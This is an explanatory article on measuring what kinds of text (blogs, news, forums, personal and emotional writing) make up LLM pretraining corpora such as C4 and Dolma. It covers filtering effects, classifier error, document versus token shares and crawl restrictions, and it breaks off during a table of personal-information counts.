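# Auditing language-model pretraining corpora by genre and register: how much text is personal or emotional

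## How a corpus is sorted into kinds of text and a share is measured

A large language model is first trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. Most of this text comes from the web. Developers often publish the corpus's size and sometimes its sources, but seldom what kinds of writing it contains. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2024) notes that even "open" models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral were released without their pretraining data. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo et al., 2025) points out that although FineWeb and DCLM are openly released corpora of several trillion tokens, neither comes with a summary of its contents.

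In an audit by genre, researchers sort a corpus's documents into kinds of text, such as news reports, shop pages, forum threads and diaries, and report how much of the corpus each kind makes up. The percentages depend partly on what is on the web and partly on the researchers' choices, many of them made before the sorting began.

### From crawl to corpus

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that goes back to 2007. Its August 2026 crawl contains 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, with 0.7 billion addresses that no earlier crawl had visited (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*). Common Crawl also lists an October 2026 crawl of 2.16 billion pages.

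The archive stores each page as HTML, which mixes the writing with menus, cookie notices and layout code. Text extraction removes these. In the August crawl, the raw page files take up 84.78 tebibytes when compressed and the text-only files 5.84. The choice of extraction tool affects which pages end up in the corpus. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three common extractors over the same pages and applied the same filters to each output. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, 61% survived with only one. jusText tends to keep full English sentences, while trafilatura is designed to keep lists, tables and comments as well. The two probably retain different amounts of forum talk, though Li and colleagues did not sort the surviving pages by genre.

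Filtering comes next and removes most of what is left. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives figures for the models' corpus, Dolma 3. The developers began with 252.6 billion web documents. They blocked spam and adult web addresses, then discarded pages that were too short, long, repetitive or full of symbols, or not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents.

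Such rules remove more of some kinds of writing than others. C4, an older corpus, drops every line without a closing punctuation mark, and Penedo and colleagues found that this rule alone removes around 30% of tokens. Song lyrics and casual posts probably lose more text to it than newspaper articles do. Many developers also add a quality filter, which is a rule or classifier used to choose which documents to keep. The Dolma 3 developers trained theirs to recognise text resembling explanatory answers and conversations with chatbots, so its scores measure similarity to that material, not writing quality in general.

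Deduplication removes copies. An exact method computes a short fingerprint of each document and keeps one document per fingerprint; a fuzzy method also catches near-copies that differ in a header or footer. In Dolma 3, exact deduplication cut 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, and further steps brought the total to 9.7 billion. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that exact deduplication alone cut another Common Crawl corpus from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Removing copies changes the measured share of each genre. A press release copied by two hundred sites counts two hundred times before deduplication and perhaps once after it, so a diary entry that nobody copied makes up a larger share of the remaining documents.

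Last, developers mix the web text with other sources, rarely in the proportions they collected. Web pages supply 76.1% of the tokens in the final Dolma 3 mix, scientific PDFs 13.6%, program code 6.9% and Wikipedia with Wikibooks 0.04%. The mix contains 409 billion tokens of code from a pool of 137 billion, so the developers must have repeated code, about three times on average. They also raised the proportion of science and software among the web pages. A share that an auditor measures in the collected text may therefore differ from the share in the text a model trained on.

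### Source, topic, register and emotion

A web page can be described in at least four ways. In an invented example, a woman writes on her WordPress blog about her father having a stroke at breakfast and how frightened she was in the ambulance. The page's source, meaning where it was collected, is a WordPress address in Common Crawl. Its topic is health, its register is the personal blog, and its emotion is fear.

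Each of these can change while others stay the same. A hospital's leaflet on strokes has the same topic but a different register, and it expresses no fear. A cheerful post about mending a bicycle on the same blog has the same source and register but a different topic and emotion.

A page's source is the easiest description to record, since the address comes with the page, but it is often a poor guide to the writing. Reddit, for example, holds jokes, tax advice and accounts of bereavement. It takes more work to record register, which linguists define as a variety of text that belongs to a particular situation. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) gives news, reviews and song lyrics as typical examples, and notes that language technology researchers more often write "genre" for much the same thing. In their WebOrganizer labelling system, Wettig and colleagues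 use "format" for a page's style, intent and venue.

Topic and register are easy to confuse, and the instructions for WebOrganizer spend some effort on keeping them apart. A book excerpt about a first date has the topic "Social Life", not "Literature". A research paper on a legal question does not have the format "Legal Notices". Wettig and colleagues then checked how far the two descriptions overlap in practice, using normalized mutual information:

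$$\mathrm{NMI}(T;F) = \frac{2\,I(T;F)}{H(T)+H(F)}$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty about the topic $T$ or the format $F$ of a page picked at random, and $I$ is how much of that uncertainty disappears when the other label is known. The result is 0 if topic and format are independent and 1 if each fully determines the other. The measured value was about 0.10, so knowing that a page concerns health helps little in guessing whether it is a blog post or a manual.

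Grouping similar pages automatically does not separate them by register either. The same study used an algorithm to sort pages into 24 clusters by overall similarity, with no categories given in advance. The clusters matched topic to a fair degree (0.46 on the same scale) and format hardly at all (0.13), so anyone who wants to count diaries has to define them first.

Emotion has no place in either of WebOrganizer's lists, and people often let "personal" stand in for it. The two are different properties. Personal text is text in which an individual speaks of their own life, experience or opinions. Emotionally expressive text conveys the emotional state of its writer or of someone in it. All four combinations exist, as these invented pages show:

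| Page | Register | Personal | Emotionally expressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The daughter's post about the ambulance | Personal blog | Yes | Yes |
| "I teach chemistry in Leeds and keep bees" | Personal "about" page | Yes | No |
| A chapter of a novel in which a widow weeps over her husband's coats | Fiction | No | Yes |
| An advertisement in which a mother bursts into tears over a photo album | Product page | No | Yes |
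| The hospital's leaflet on strokes | Informational article | No | No |

So the share of emotional text in a corpus can be higher or lower than the share of blogs. The share of personal text also differs somewhat from the share of blogs, because WebOrganizer classifies memoirs as professional nonfiction, and a comment thread can contain a dozen people's accounts of their own divorces.

### From labels to a percentage

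An audit has five steps: choose categories, label a sample, train a classifier on the sample, run it over the corpus and add up the results.

The measured shares depend on the choice of categories, including whether a document may belong to more than one. WebOrganizer gives each page a single format, the most prominent, so its 24 shares sum to 100%. The scheme that Myntti and colleagues used allows a document to have no register, one or several, and they call a document with several a hybrid. A recipe that opens with a long family memory can then count under two registers, so the shares may overlap. Such a scheme also requires a threshold, the score above which a label applies. Myntti and colleagues set it at 0.4 for English, and a lower value would have given every register more documents.

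People can label the sample by reading the pages, which is slow, or a large language model can label it from written instructions. Running a large model over every page of a corpus would cost too much, so researchers usually train a small classifier to imitate the large model's labels, a method called distillation. Wettig and colleagues had a model with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) label 100,000 pages. They trained a model with 140 million parameters first on a million labels from a cheaper model and then on 80,000 of the large model's labels, keeping the rest for testing. They used the large model's probabilities rather than only its final choices, so the training data reflected how uncertain each label was. The small model then labelled a corpus of 200 billion tokens.

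For Dolma 3, the developers further distilled WebOrganizer's topic classifier into a simpler, faster one. They did this only for topic, so their labels sort the web pages into 24 subjects but can't be used to count blogs or manuals.

The accuracy reported for a distilled classifier can measure its agreement with the larger model rather than its correctness. Wettig and colleagues report that their format classifier is 91.8% accurate, which means that its label matched the large model's on 91.8% of the test pages where the large model was at least 75% confident. Those pages made up 79% of the test set. If the large model mislabels a company's chatty announcement as a personal blog and the small model gives it the same label, the test counts that label as correct.

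### Errors and agreement

Suppose people have carefully checked 1,000 pages and found 100 personal blogs. A classifier labels 120 of the pages as blogs. It is correct on 80 of these and wrong on 40, and it misses the other 20 blogs.

Accuracy is the proportion of all pages that the classifier labels correctly. Here that is 940 of 1,000, or 94%. This makes the classifier look better than it is, since a program that never applied the label "blog" would reach 90%.

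Precision is the proportion of pages labelled as blogs that are blogs, here 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall, which medical researchers call sensitivity, is the proportion of blogs that the classifier finds, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the proportion of non-blogs that the classifier does not label as blogs, here 860 of 900, or about 96%. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is closer to the lower of the two. In this example it is 0.73.

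The classifier would report that blogs make up 12% of these pages, when their true share, or prevalence, is 10%. That error is tolerable, but it grows quickly as a category becomes rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 pages were blogs, and recall and specificity stayed the same, the classifier would find 8 of them and wrongly add about 44 others. It would report a share of 5.2% when the true share is 1%. Statisticians can correct a reported share if they know the classifier's error rates on comparable text. Without those rates, a small percentage reported for a rare kind of writing may consist mostly of mistakes.

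All of this assumes that the checked labels are right, and for genre there is often no plain fact to check against. Researchers therefore also ask whether two annotators, working separately, choose the same label. Raw agreement misleads for the same reason that accuracy does: if blogs are rare, two people who both answer "not a blog" nearly every time will agree nearly every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which describes a labelled web corpus of 24 trillion tokens, gives the formula

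$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the agreement observed and $P_e$ the agreement one would expect by chance. Say that two annotators each call 10% of pages personal and agree on 90% of all pages. By chance alone they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, far less impressive than 90%. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

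Krippendorff's alpha serves the same purpose and also works with more than two annotators and with missing labels. It compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. Agreement can be high even when the categories are weak. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026), a study of category systems in software engineering, warns that agreement may be high because annotators use only a few of the available labels, so it also reports the percentage of labels used at least once.

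Who the annotators are also matters. In *Essential-Web v1.0*, the two reference annotators are language models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Each may give up to two labels, and they count as agreeing if they share one. A high kappa under those conditions is good evidence that the definitions are clear to language models, but it doesn't show whether human readers would classify the text the same way.

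### Documents or tokens

A genre's share can be measured in documents or in tokens, and this choice can change the result by more than most classifier errors do. For example, if a corpus contains 90 comment pages of 200 tokens each and 10 reports of 5,000 tokens each, comments make up 90% of the documents but about 26% of the tokens (18,000 of 68,000).

Real corpora show the same effect. In the source pool for Olmo's Dolma 3 corpus, scientific PDFs make up about 1% of documents (101 million of 9.97 billion) but about 10% of tokens (972 billion of 9.31 trillion).

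Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Document share is closer to how many separate pieces of writing a corpus contains, while token share is closer to what a model trains on, since the model predicts tokens and a long report contains many more of them than a short comment. Token share is still coarse when the labels apply to whole documents, because every token on a page takes the page's label. If a page has a news article followed by forty angry comments and the classifier labels the page as news, the comments count as news too.

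To turn document shares into token shares one needs the average length of each kind of text. If category $c$ has document share $d_c$ and average length $L_c$, its token share is

$$t_c = \frac{d_c L_c}{\sum_k d_k L_k}$$

where the sum runs over all categories and each document belongs to exactly one. Published audits do not settle on one unit. WebOrganizer's shares count tokens. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), the report on a large multilingual web corpus, gives its register labels as percentages of documents, while Myntti and colleagues, working with the English part of the previous HPLT release, list the registers in tokens. If personal posts tend to be shorter than the average page, a count by documents will make a corpus look more personal than a count by tokens does.

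## C4 described by website: the 2021 audit and its successors

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages that Google researchers made in 2019. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as training text for the language model T5, and researchers later used it to train the larger Switch Transformer. Outsiders can download C4, and several groups have tried to describe it by the websites its pages came from. They label each website as a whole, for example as "news" or "shop", and count all of its text under that label, which takes much less work than classifying every page.

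### C4's filters

Raffel and colleagues started from the text of Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) list the main filters applied to it in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. Besides the closing-punctuation rule, these drop lines with fewer than three words, pages with fewer than five sentences, pages containing the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", and pages that a language detector rates as less than 99% likely to be English. They also drop every page with a curly bracket because, according to Raffel and colleagues, curly brackets are common in JavaScript and other programming languages but not in natural text. A blocklist then removes any page containing a word from a "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".

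Dodge and colleagues released three versions of the corpus, which show how much text the filters removed:

| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages before the other filters | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| C4 | 365 million | 156 billion |

The filters other than the blocklist removed about 86% of the tokens. Much of that was probably menus, code and notices, but these filters would also have removed a three-sentence forum reply. Dodge and colleagues studied in detail only what the blocklist removed, so their audit doesn't show how much casual writing the other filters removed.

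### The leading websites

Dodge and colleagues counted tokens by website and by top-level domain, the last part of an address, such as .com or .gov. Most top-level domains reveal little about the writing, since anyone can register a .com, .org or .net address, and all three rank high in C4. Domains limited to one kind of owner are more informative. US government sites (.gov) supply a significant amount of text, and US military sites (.mil) supply 33.9 million tokens from 58,394 pages. The paper describes the military sites as an unexpected source, though they make up only about 0.02% of the corpus.

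Google's patent site ranked first among individual websites, and patents.com was in the top ten. The rest of the top 25 included Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times*, Al Jazeera, the scientific publishers PLOS, Frontiers and Springer, the document platform Scribd and the stock-advice site Fool.com. This list overlaps very little with the 25 most visited websites. A site ranks high in C4 if it has a lot of long, well-punctuated text that a crawler can reach, and patents fit that description better than social media does. The paper mentions no blogging host or forum in its discussion of the top sites.

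Google's patent site ranks first but supplies only about 0.02% of the documents in C4. The paper's counts by patent office add up to roughly 90,700 documents from the site.

The patents in C4 were the audit's main evidence of machine-generated text. Google automatically translates foreign patents into English, and more than 10% of the patents in C4 came from offices that require another language, such as those of Japan, China and South Korea. The machine-translated share may be lower, because some of those offices also accept translations supplied by applicants. Many older patents were scanned and converted to text by character-recognition software, which introduces misspellings and leaves out words. Dodge and colleagues did not estimate how much machine-written text the rest of C4 contains.

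The 2021 auditors also estimated the pages' ages by looking up when the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages, had first recorded each of a million randomly chosen addresses. By this measure, 92% of the pages came from 2011 to 2019, with some dating back another decade. The Archive had records for only about 65% of the addresses, and it sometimes records a page many months after its creation, so some of the text is older than its date suggests. In a separate sample of 175,000 addresses, 51.3% of pages were on servers in the United States. India had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03% as many, although a server's location is weak evidence of where a writer lives.

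Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for word-for-word copies of the answers to standard language tests. One of these tests, TIFU, comes closer to personal and emotional writing because it uses Reddit posts in which people describe their own blunders. About 25% of its short summaries (19,843 of 79,740) appeared in C4, against 2% of its long ones. Some of the short matches may be coincidences, since a common sentence can turn up anywhere, but at least some of these confessions probably reached the corpus.

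In the other test, the researchers measured tone by counting positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" or "Arab". Positive words made up 73.2% of the total near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab". This 7.5-point gap shrank to 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles and disappeared in Al Jazeera's. Knowing which website a text came from therefore gives some information about its tone. But a paragraph can score as positive whatever its writer felt, because the counts measure only the words around a group's name.

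### What the blocklist removed

The blocklist began as a way to keep embarrassing suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. It contains slurs and "porn", but also "sex", so the filter can remove a page of advice for new parents as well as pornography.

The version sizes in the table above show that the blocklist removed longer pages on average. It removed 30 million documents with 42 billion tokens, an average of 1,400 tokens each, while the remaining documents average about 430. A long page has more chances to contain a forbidden word, so a memoir chapter or a thread of two hundred comments is more likely to be removed than a short notice, even if its language is no coarser.

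Dodge and colleagues used an algorithm to sort a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, religion, law, politics, gaming and infant care.

They then measured which identities the filter affected most, using 22 search patterns for words such as "gay", "Muslim" and "female". For each they computed pointwise mutual information,

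$$\mathrm{PMI}(m,f) = \log \frac{P(m,f)}{P(m)\,P(f)}$$

where $m$ means that a document mentions the identity and $f$ that the blocklist removes it. The value is zero if mentions and removal are unrelated and positive if they occur together more often than chance predicts. Words for sexual orientation scored highest. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% and 36% of them respectively to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

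The blocklist's removal rates differed most by dialect. A statistical model that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets estimated which variety of English each document most resembled. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English. In the finished corpus, African American English accounts for 0.07% of documents and White-aligned English for 97.8%.

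The 0.07% figure is the weaker result, because the category is so rare and a model trained on tweets may often misclassify longer and more formal web pages. The sevenfold gap in removal rates is harder to dismiss. Some of that gap may reflect register as well as dialect, because the documents that most resemble tweets are likely to be informal, and people swear more in informal writing. If so, the blocklist also removed personal posts at a higher rate than company pages. Dodge and colleagues did not label register, so their figures can't show whether this happened. They recommend that developers stop using blocklists on web text.

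### The Washington Post's categories

In 2023 *The Washington Post* tried to sort all of C4 by type of website. Two of its journalists, Szu Yu Chen and Kevin Schaul, describe the process in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources that make AI chatbots sound so smart*. They first planned to categorise the 1,000 largest sites by hand, but these held only 8% of C4's tokens. The Allen Institute for AI, where several of the 2021 auditors worked, then gave them the full list of 15.7 million sites.

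The journalists merged mobile and foreign-language versions of the same site and took categories from Similarweb, a company that sells data on web traffic. Similarweb had categories for about 10 million sites, roughly two-thirds of the total. The journalists then inspected and reorganised these by hand, measured each site's size in tokens and published the result as a tree map, a chart in which each category's area shows its share. They do not repeat the percentages in their account of the method.

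The other 92% of C4's tokens come from more than 15 million smaller sites, which average about 9,000 tokens each. When the software developer Simon Willison (2023) looked up his blog in the *Post*'s search tool, it ranked 106,649th with 189,767 tokens, or 0.0001% of the total. An audit limited to famous websites would miss nearly all such blogs, even if together they make up a large part of the corpus.

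Chen and Schaul say that many sites in the unclassified third were no longer accessible. This gap is serious because the missing sites probably include a disproportionate share of personal pages. Companies and newspapers usually keep their addresses, while people often let a personal blog lapse when they lose interest or stop paying for the domain. Some professional sites disappear too. In *Search the 15.7 million websites in Google's C4 dataset*, Goodwin found Marketing Land, a trade publication that existed in 2019 and has since closed.

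Similarweb's categories are also designed for comparing businesses with their competitors, and they mostly describe what a site is about. A clinic's home page and a patient's blog about chemotherapy may both count as health. In the previous section's terms, the *Post*'s categories mix topic with register.

### Site types in three corpora

In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues had people label the websites instead. They examined about 14,000 sites used in C4 and two later corpora, RefinedWeb and Dolma. All three corpora derive at least partly from Common Crawl. They mainly wanted to know whether site owners allow their text to be used for AI, but they also recorded what kind of site each was.

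They drew two samples. The first, the "head", combines the 2,000 largest sites from each corpus, 3,950 in all. For the second, they picked 10,000 sites at random from the 10.1 million that occur in all three corpora, and chose 2,000 of these for human labelling. The annotators browsed each site and recorded its purpose, any paywall or advertising, and whether users wrote much of its content. Reddit counted as user content, but Wikipedia and the *New York Times* did not, because editors review what users submit to them.

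To estimate token shares for a whole corpus, the researchers combined what they observed in the head with what the random sample implied for everything else. In symbols,

$$\hat{s}_c = h\,s_c^{\text{head}} + (1-h)\,\hat{s}_c^{\text{rest}}$$

where $h$ is the head's share of all tokens, $s_c^{\text{head}}$ is category $c$'s share within the head, and $\hat{s}_c^{\text{rest}}$ is the estimate for the remaining sites. The first two columns below give percentages of sites, and the last three give estimated percentages of tokens with their 95% margins.

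| Type of site | Largest 2,000 sites | Random sites | C4 tokens | RefinedWeb tokens | Dolma tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, organisation or personal site | 12.7 | 71.2 | 48.5 ± 13.3 | 57.3 ± 24.2 | 46.3 ± 14.2 |
| Blog | 3.9 | 15.1 | 23.2 ± 11.3 | 16.3 ± 16.0 | 20.1 ± 11.9 |
| Shop | 10.1 | 10.6 | 20.0 ± 17.8 | 32.6 ± 37.6 | 17.7 ± 19.1 |
| News or periodical | 50.0 | 5.3 | 11.5 ± 3.9 | 16.8 ± 10.8 | 22.9 ± 10.9 |
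| Social media or forum | 11.8 | 1.6 | 5.1 ± 4.8 | 5.4 ± 8.9 | 14.9 ± 8.3 |
| Encyclopedia or database | 11.1 | 0.4 | 3.5 ± 3.4 | 5.8 ± 9.8 | 5.1 ± 5.8 |

The shares for C4, including the academic, government and other sites left out of the table, sum to about 120%, so some sites must have received more than one label. Half of the biggest sites publish news, compared with only about one in twenty randomly sampled sites. Blogs are almost four times as common in the random sample as among the biggest sites.

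On these estimates, blogs account for more of C4's tokens than news does, but the margins are wide. The blog share could be from 12% to 35%, and the margin for shops in RefinedWeb extends below zero. Websites vary so much in size that a few large shops among 2,000 sampled sites can change the result by many percentage points. The random sample was also drawn only from sites that occur in all three corpora, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that these may be better known or better written than the rest. These 10.1 million sites make up 64% of the sites in C4 but only 22% of those in Dolma.

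About half of C4's tokens fall into the largest category in the table, which the annotators' instructions define as "Company/Organization/Personal website". The instructions give General Electric's site as the example, but a retired teacher's home page would also belong in this category. It is the least helpful category for measuring personal text because the published figures do not separate personal sites from those of companies and organizations.

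### Crawling restrictions since 2023

A site owner can ask crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which parts of the site. The file has no legal force and works only if the crawler's operator chooses to obey it. Longpre and colleagues used archived copies to track these files and the sites' terms of service month by month from 2016 to April 2024.

Restrictions rose steeply after OpenAI announced in August 2023 that its crawler, GPTBot, would obey robots.txt files. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora came from sites that fully barred at least one of the AI developers or web archives in the study. By April 2024, the share had risen to 5 to 7% overall and 20 to 33% among the largest sites. News sites changed most, with the share of their tokens under full restrictions rising from 3% to nearly 45% in the sample of largest sites.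 Terms of service restricted crawling or AI use for around 45% of C4, though crawlers seldom take them into account.

These restrictions did not change C4, which dates from 2019, but they do affect corpora that developers build from newer crawls, though less than the headline figures suggest. Among C4's largest sites, those that barred OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens and those that barred Common Crawl held 13.3%. A corpus made from Common Crawl loses only the second group. Longpre and colleagues expected future crawls to contain less text from news, social media and forums, and relatively more from shops and organisations.

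*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) is the closest thing to an update. It covers the million most visited websites and uses categories from the internet company Cloudflare. By September 2025, 10.6% of these sites fully blocked GPTBot and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl. Among the top thousand, a quarter blocked GPTBot. The rate was above 14% for entertainment sites and for news and politics, but 4% for shops. In a separate list of 3,668 news outlets, it was 34.2% overall and 55.4% for those rated high for factual accuracy.

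They also checked whether the corpora had changed over time. In FineWeb, a filtered English corpus made from Common Crawl, the share of tokens from outlets with that high rating fell from 0.46% in the 2020 portion to 0.26% in the 2025 portion. This fits the prediction about news, although other changes in crawling or publishing over those five years could also have caused the drop. They found little distortion across broad categories. A billion-token sample from a 2025 crawl resembled the popular web, except that it had less adult material and more German. They did not report separate figures for blogs or diaries.

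Bloggers may have less say than newspapers over whether crawlers collect their text. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) distinguishes site owners who write their own robots.txt from those who copy one, switch on a setting or accept their platform's default. It cites an estimate that content management systems or search-optimisation tools generate at least 10% of these files. If a large blogging host changed its default, thousands of diaries could drop out of the next crawl without any decision by their writers.

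Developers can also apply a website's current crawling restrictions to text collected before the site adopted them. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss open model whose developers removed a site's pages from every earlier crawl in FineWeb if the site had since blocked any AI crawler on a list. This removed a larger share of tokens from English text than from text in other languages.

### What a website's name reveals about register

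A website's name is a good guide to the site's register when the site publishes only one kind of text. Nearly every page on a patent site is a patent, so an auditor can count those pages without a text classifier and its errors. Anyone can check the label an auditor gives a site by visiting it.

Many sites mix several kinds of writing. A newspaper's site contains reports, recipes, obituaries, first-person essays and readers' comments. Longpre and colleagues gave their annotators "Video game news, forums, art, and retail" as a sample description of a single site. Scribd can hold almost anything users choose to upload.

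Blogging hosts are the hardest to audit by website. One host may hold a widower's diary, a candle shop and a page of casino spam links. If each has its own subdomain, such as anna.example.com, an auditor can count them as three sites, unless someone has already merged the subdomains. If their addresses differ only after the slash, as those of users' pages on Medium and Reddit often do, any count by website combines them.

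The size of the resulting error is easy to work out in principle. If site type $s$ holds a share $w_s$ of a corpus's tokens, and a fraction $p_s$ of that type's text is personal, then the personal share of the corpus is

$$P = \sum_s w_s\, p_s$$

Website audits estimate $w_s$, the share of a corpus that comes from each type of site, but do not measure $p_s$, the fraction of each type's text that is personal. The two calculations below combine Longpre and colleagues' estimates for C4 with invented values of $p_s$. Both ignore the overlap between labels and assume that only three types of site contain personal text. If personal text makes up 60% of the writing on blogs, 50% on social media and forums, and 5% on company, organisation and personal sites, then about 19% of C4 is personal. If the fractions are 20%, 20% and 1%, about 6% of C4 is personal. The website data are equally compatible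 with both sets of fractions.

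## Dolma described by source

Dolma is an English corpus of about three trillion tokens that the Allen Institute for AI built to train its OLMo models and released for others to study. C4 comes from a single crawl, whereas Dolma combines web pages with five other sources. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, describe version 1.6:

| Source | Kind of document | Gigabytes | Documents (millions) | Tokens (billions) | Share of tokens |
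|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Web pages | 9,812 | 3,734 | 2,479 | 81.0% |
| GitHub | Program code | 1,043 | 210 | 411 | 13.4% |
| Reddit | Social media | 339 | 377 | 89 | 2.9% |
| Semantic Scholar | Academic papers | 268 | 38.8 | 70 | 2.3% |
| Project Gutenberg | Books | 20.4 | 0.056 | 6.0 | 0.2% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | Encyclopedic | 16.2 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 0.1% |

The shares in the last column are calculated from the token counts. The paper's text gives slightly lower figures for two sources, 2.28 trillion tokens for web pages and 80 billion for Reddit. The web-page figures probably differ because the developers added a refiltered copy of C4 to that source. *OLMo* (2024), the report on the first models trained on Dolma, also gives the amount of data from each source.

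### Reddit and books as stand-ins

Reddit supplies 2.9% of Dolma's tokens but 8.6% of its documents, because its posts average 236 tokens while web pages average 664. The 56,000 Gutenberg books average about 107,000 tokens each, so they make up 0.2% of the tokens but only about one in 78,000 documents.

The first share probably far understates how much of Dolma is conversational, and the second how much is narrative. Dolma counts forums other than Reddit, and the comments under blog posts and news articles, as web pages. Longpre and colleagues estimated that social media and forum sites supply about 15% of Dolma's tokens. Even the bottom of their range, 6.6%, is more than twice the Reddit share, although their figure counts everything on a site and may be for another version of the corpus.

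The book share has the same problem, since news features, fan fiction and travel diaries are all on the web. Gutenberg also holds many books that aren't stories, such as histories and sermons. Most of its books were published before 1927, because it collects works that are out of copyright in the United States. Dolma's developers deliberately left out Books3, a collection of books at the centre of copyright lawsuits. The book share therefore mostly measures old books. A later section describes a study that scored Dolma passages for narrative directly.

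### How Reddit threads became single posts

A Reddit discussion is a tree of comments and replies under an opening submission. Soldaini and colleagues took the posts from Pushshift, an archive of Reddit data, and tried three ways of turning these trees into documents. The first made every submission and comment a separate document. The second joined comments from the same thread into a dialogue, up to a set depth, and kept submissions as separate documents. The third put a whole thread into one document, with indentation showing each comment's depth.

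Dolma's developers trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on each version and compared the results on standard tests. Separate posts did best, so Dolma contains separate posts. The developers suspect that the formatting needed to join posts harmed the other two versions. The tests covered science questions, common sense, pronouns and reading comprehension, but none required a model to follow a conversation, so the results are weak evidence about which format would best teach a model how people talk to each other.

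The developers then dropped several kinds of post:

- comments shorter than 500 characters and submissions shorter than 400
- posts longer than 40,000 characters
- comments with fewer than three votes, counting upvotes minus downvotes
- posts that their authors had deleted or marked "over 18", or that moderators had removed
- everything from 26,123 subreddits (Reddit's separate forums) that Reddit had banned or that carried a lot of sexual or otherwise explicit material.

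They also removed posts that contained an email address, phone number or IP address. However, the paper's datasheet, a standard questionnaire about the corpus, gives 500 characters as the minimum length for submissions too, and describes masking personal details instead of removing the post.

The length rule probably reduces coverage of conversation most. Its 500-character minimum is a little over 100 words at the average word length in Dolma's Reddit text. Suppose a man writes 300 words about his divorce, a stranger answers "Same here, it gets easier after the first winter", and he thanks her. Dolma can keep the first post but drops both replies. Most of what people do in conversation, such as agreeing, consoling, interrupting and asking what someone meant, takes far fewer than 100 words. The surviving text may be highly personal, but it consists of long turns by single speakers. Dolma's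 metadata records each post's thread, so a researcher could regroup the surviving posts by thread, though without the missing replies.

The vote rule removes low-scoring comments because, according to Dolma's developers, they tend to lie deep in a thread and are more likely to lead to emotionally charged discussion. The developers did not measure how much emotional writing the rule removed. A comment can also have few votes because few people saw it.

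The paper doesn't show how much of Reddit these filters removed in total. It lists 378 million posts as the starting material and 377 million Reddit documents in the finished corpus. Filters this strict must have removed far more than a million posts, so the first number probably counts posts that had already passed most of the filters.

### The "web pages" label

Dolma's web pages come from 25 Common Crawl snapshots made between 2020 and 2023. The developers filtered them with fixed rules, such as a minimum of 50 words and a limit on repeated lines, rather than a trained quality classifier. They also removed any paragraph that did not end in punctuation, and any sentence that a classifier trained on online comments rated as hateful or obscene. In a footnote, they object to the term "quality filter" because such filters select text by criteria that are "inherently ideological".

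One of Dolma's tools scored the pages by how closely their wording resembled Wikipedia's. It put 21.9% of the content in the most similar group, 28.5% in the middle and 49.6% in the least similar. This score comes closest to describing how the pages are written, but it does not separate registers, since a diary and a list of car parts can both be unlike Wikipedia.

The developers also counted tokens by website. Google's patent site contributed the most, as in C4, followed by the sites of two scientific publishers, Nature and Frontiers. According to the datasheet, "there are no labels associated with instances", where an instance is a single document. Soldaini and colleagues add that the corpus is too large for anyone to inspect fully.

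The source table gives little information about how much of Dolma is personal text. As a rough estimate, suppose that only web pages and Reddit contain any. The personal share could then be anywhere from 0 to 84%, because those two sources make up 84% of the tokens and their labels don't show how much of the text is personal.

### What's In My Big Data?

Researchers can learn about a corpus by counting strings of characters, without sorting its documents. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a tool for this in *What's In My Big Data?* and ran sixteen analyses on ten corpora. The ten included C4 and peS2o, Dolma's collection of academic papers, but not Dolma as a whole. Dolma's developers later used the tool for their own count of websites.

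The analysis of personal information sounds the most relevant of these. The researchers used fixed patterns to search for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, then checked 100 random matches by hand for each type and corpus. The percentages in brackets give the precision of the matches.

| Corpus | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 7.6 million (99%) | 19.7 million (92%) |
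| OSCAR | 62.8 million (100%) | 107 million (91%) |
| RedPajama | 35.2 million (100%) | 70.2 million (94%) |
| mC4, English part | 201 million (92%) | 4 billion (66%) |
| peS2o | 418,000 (97%) | 227,000 (31%) |

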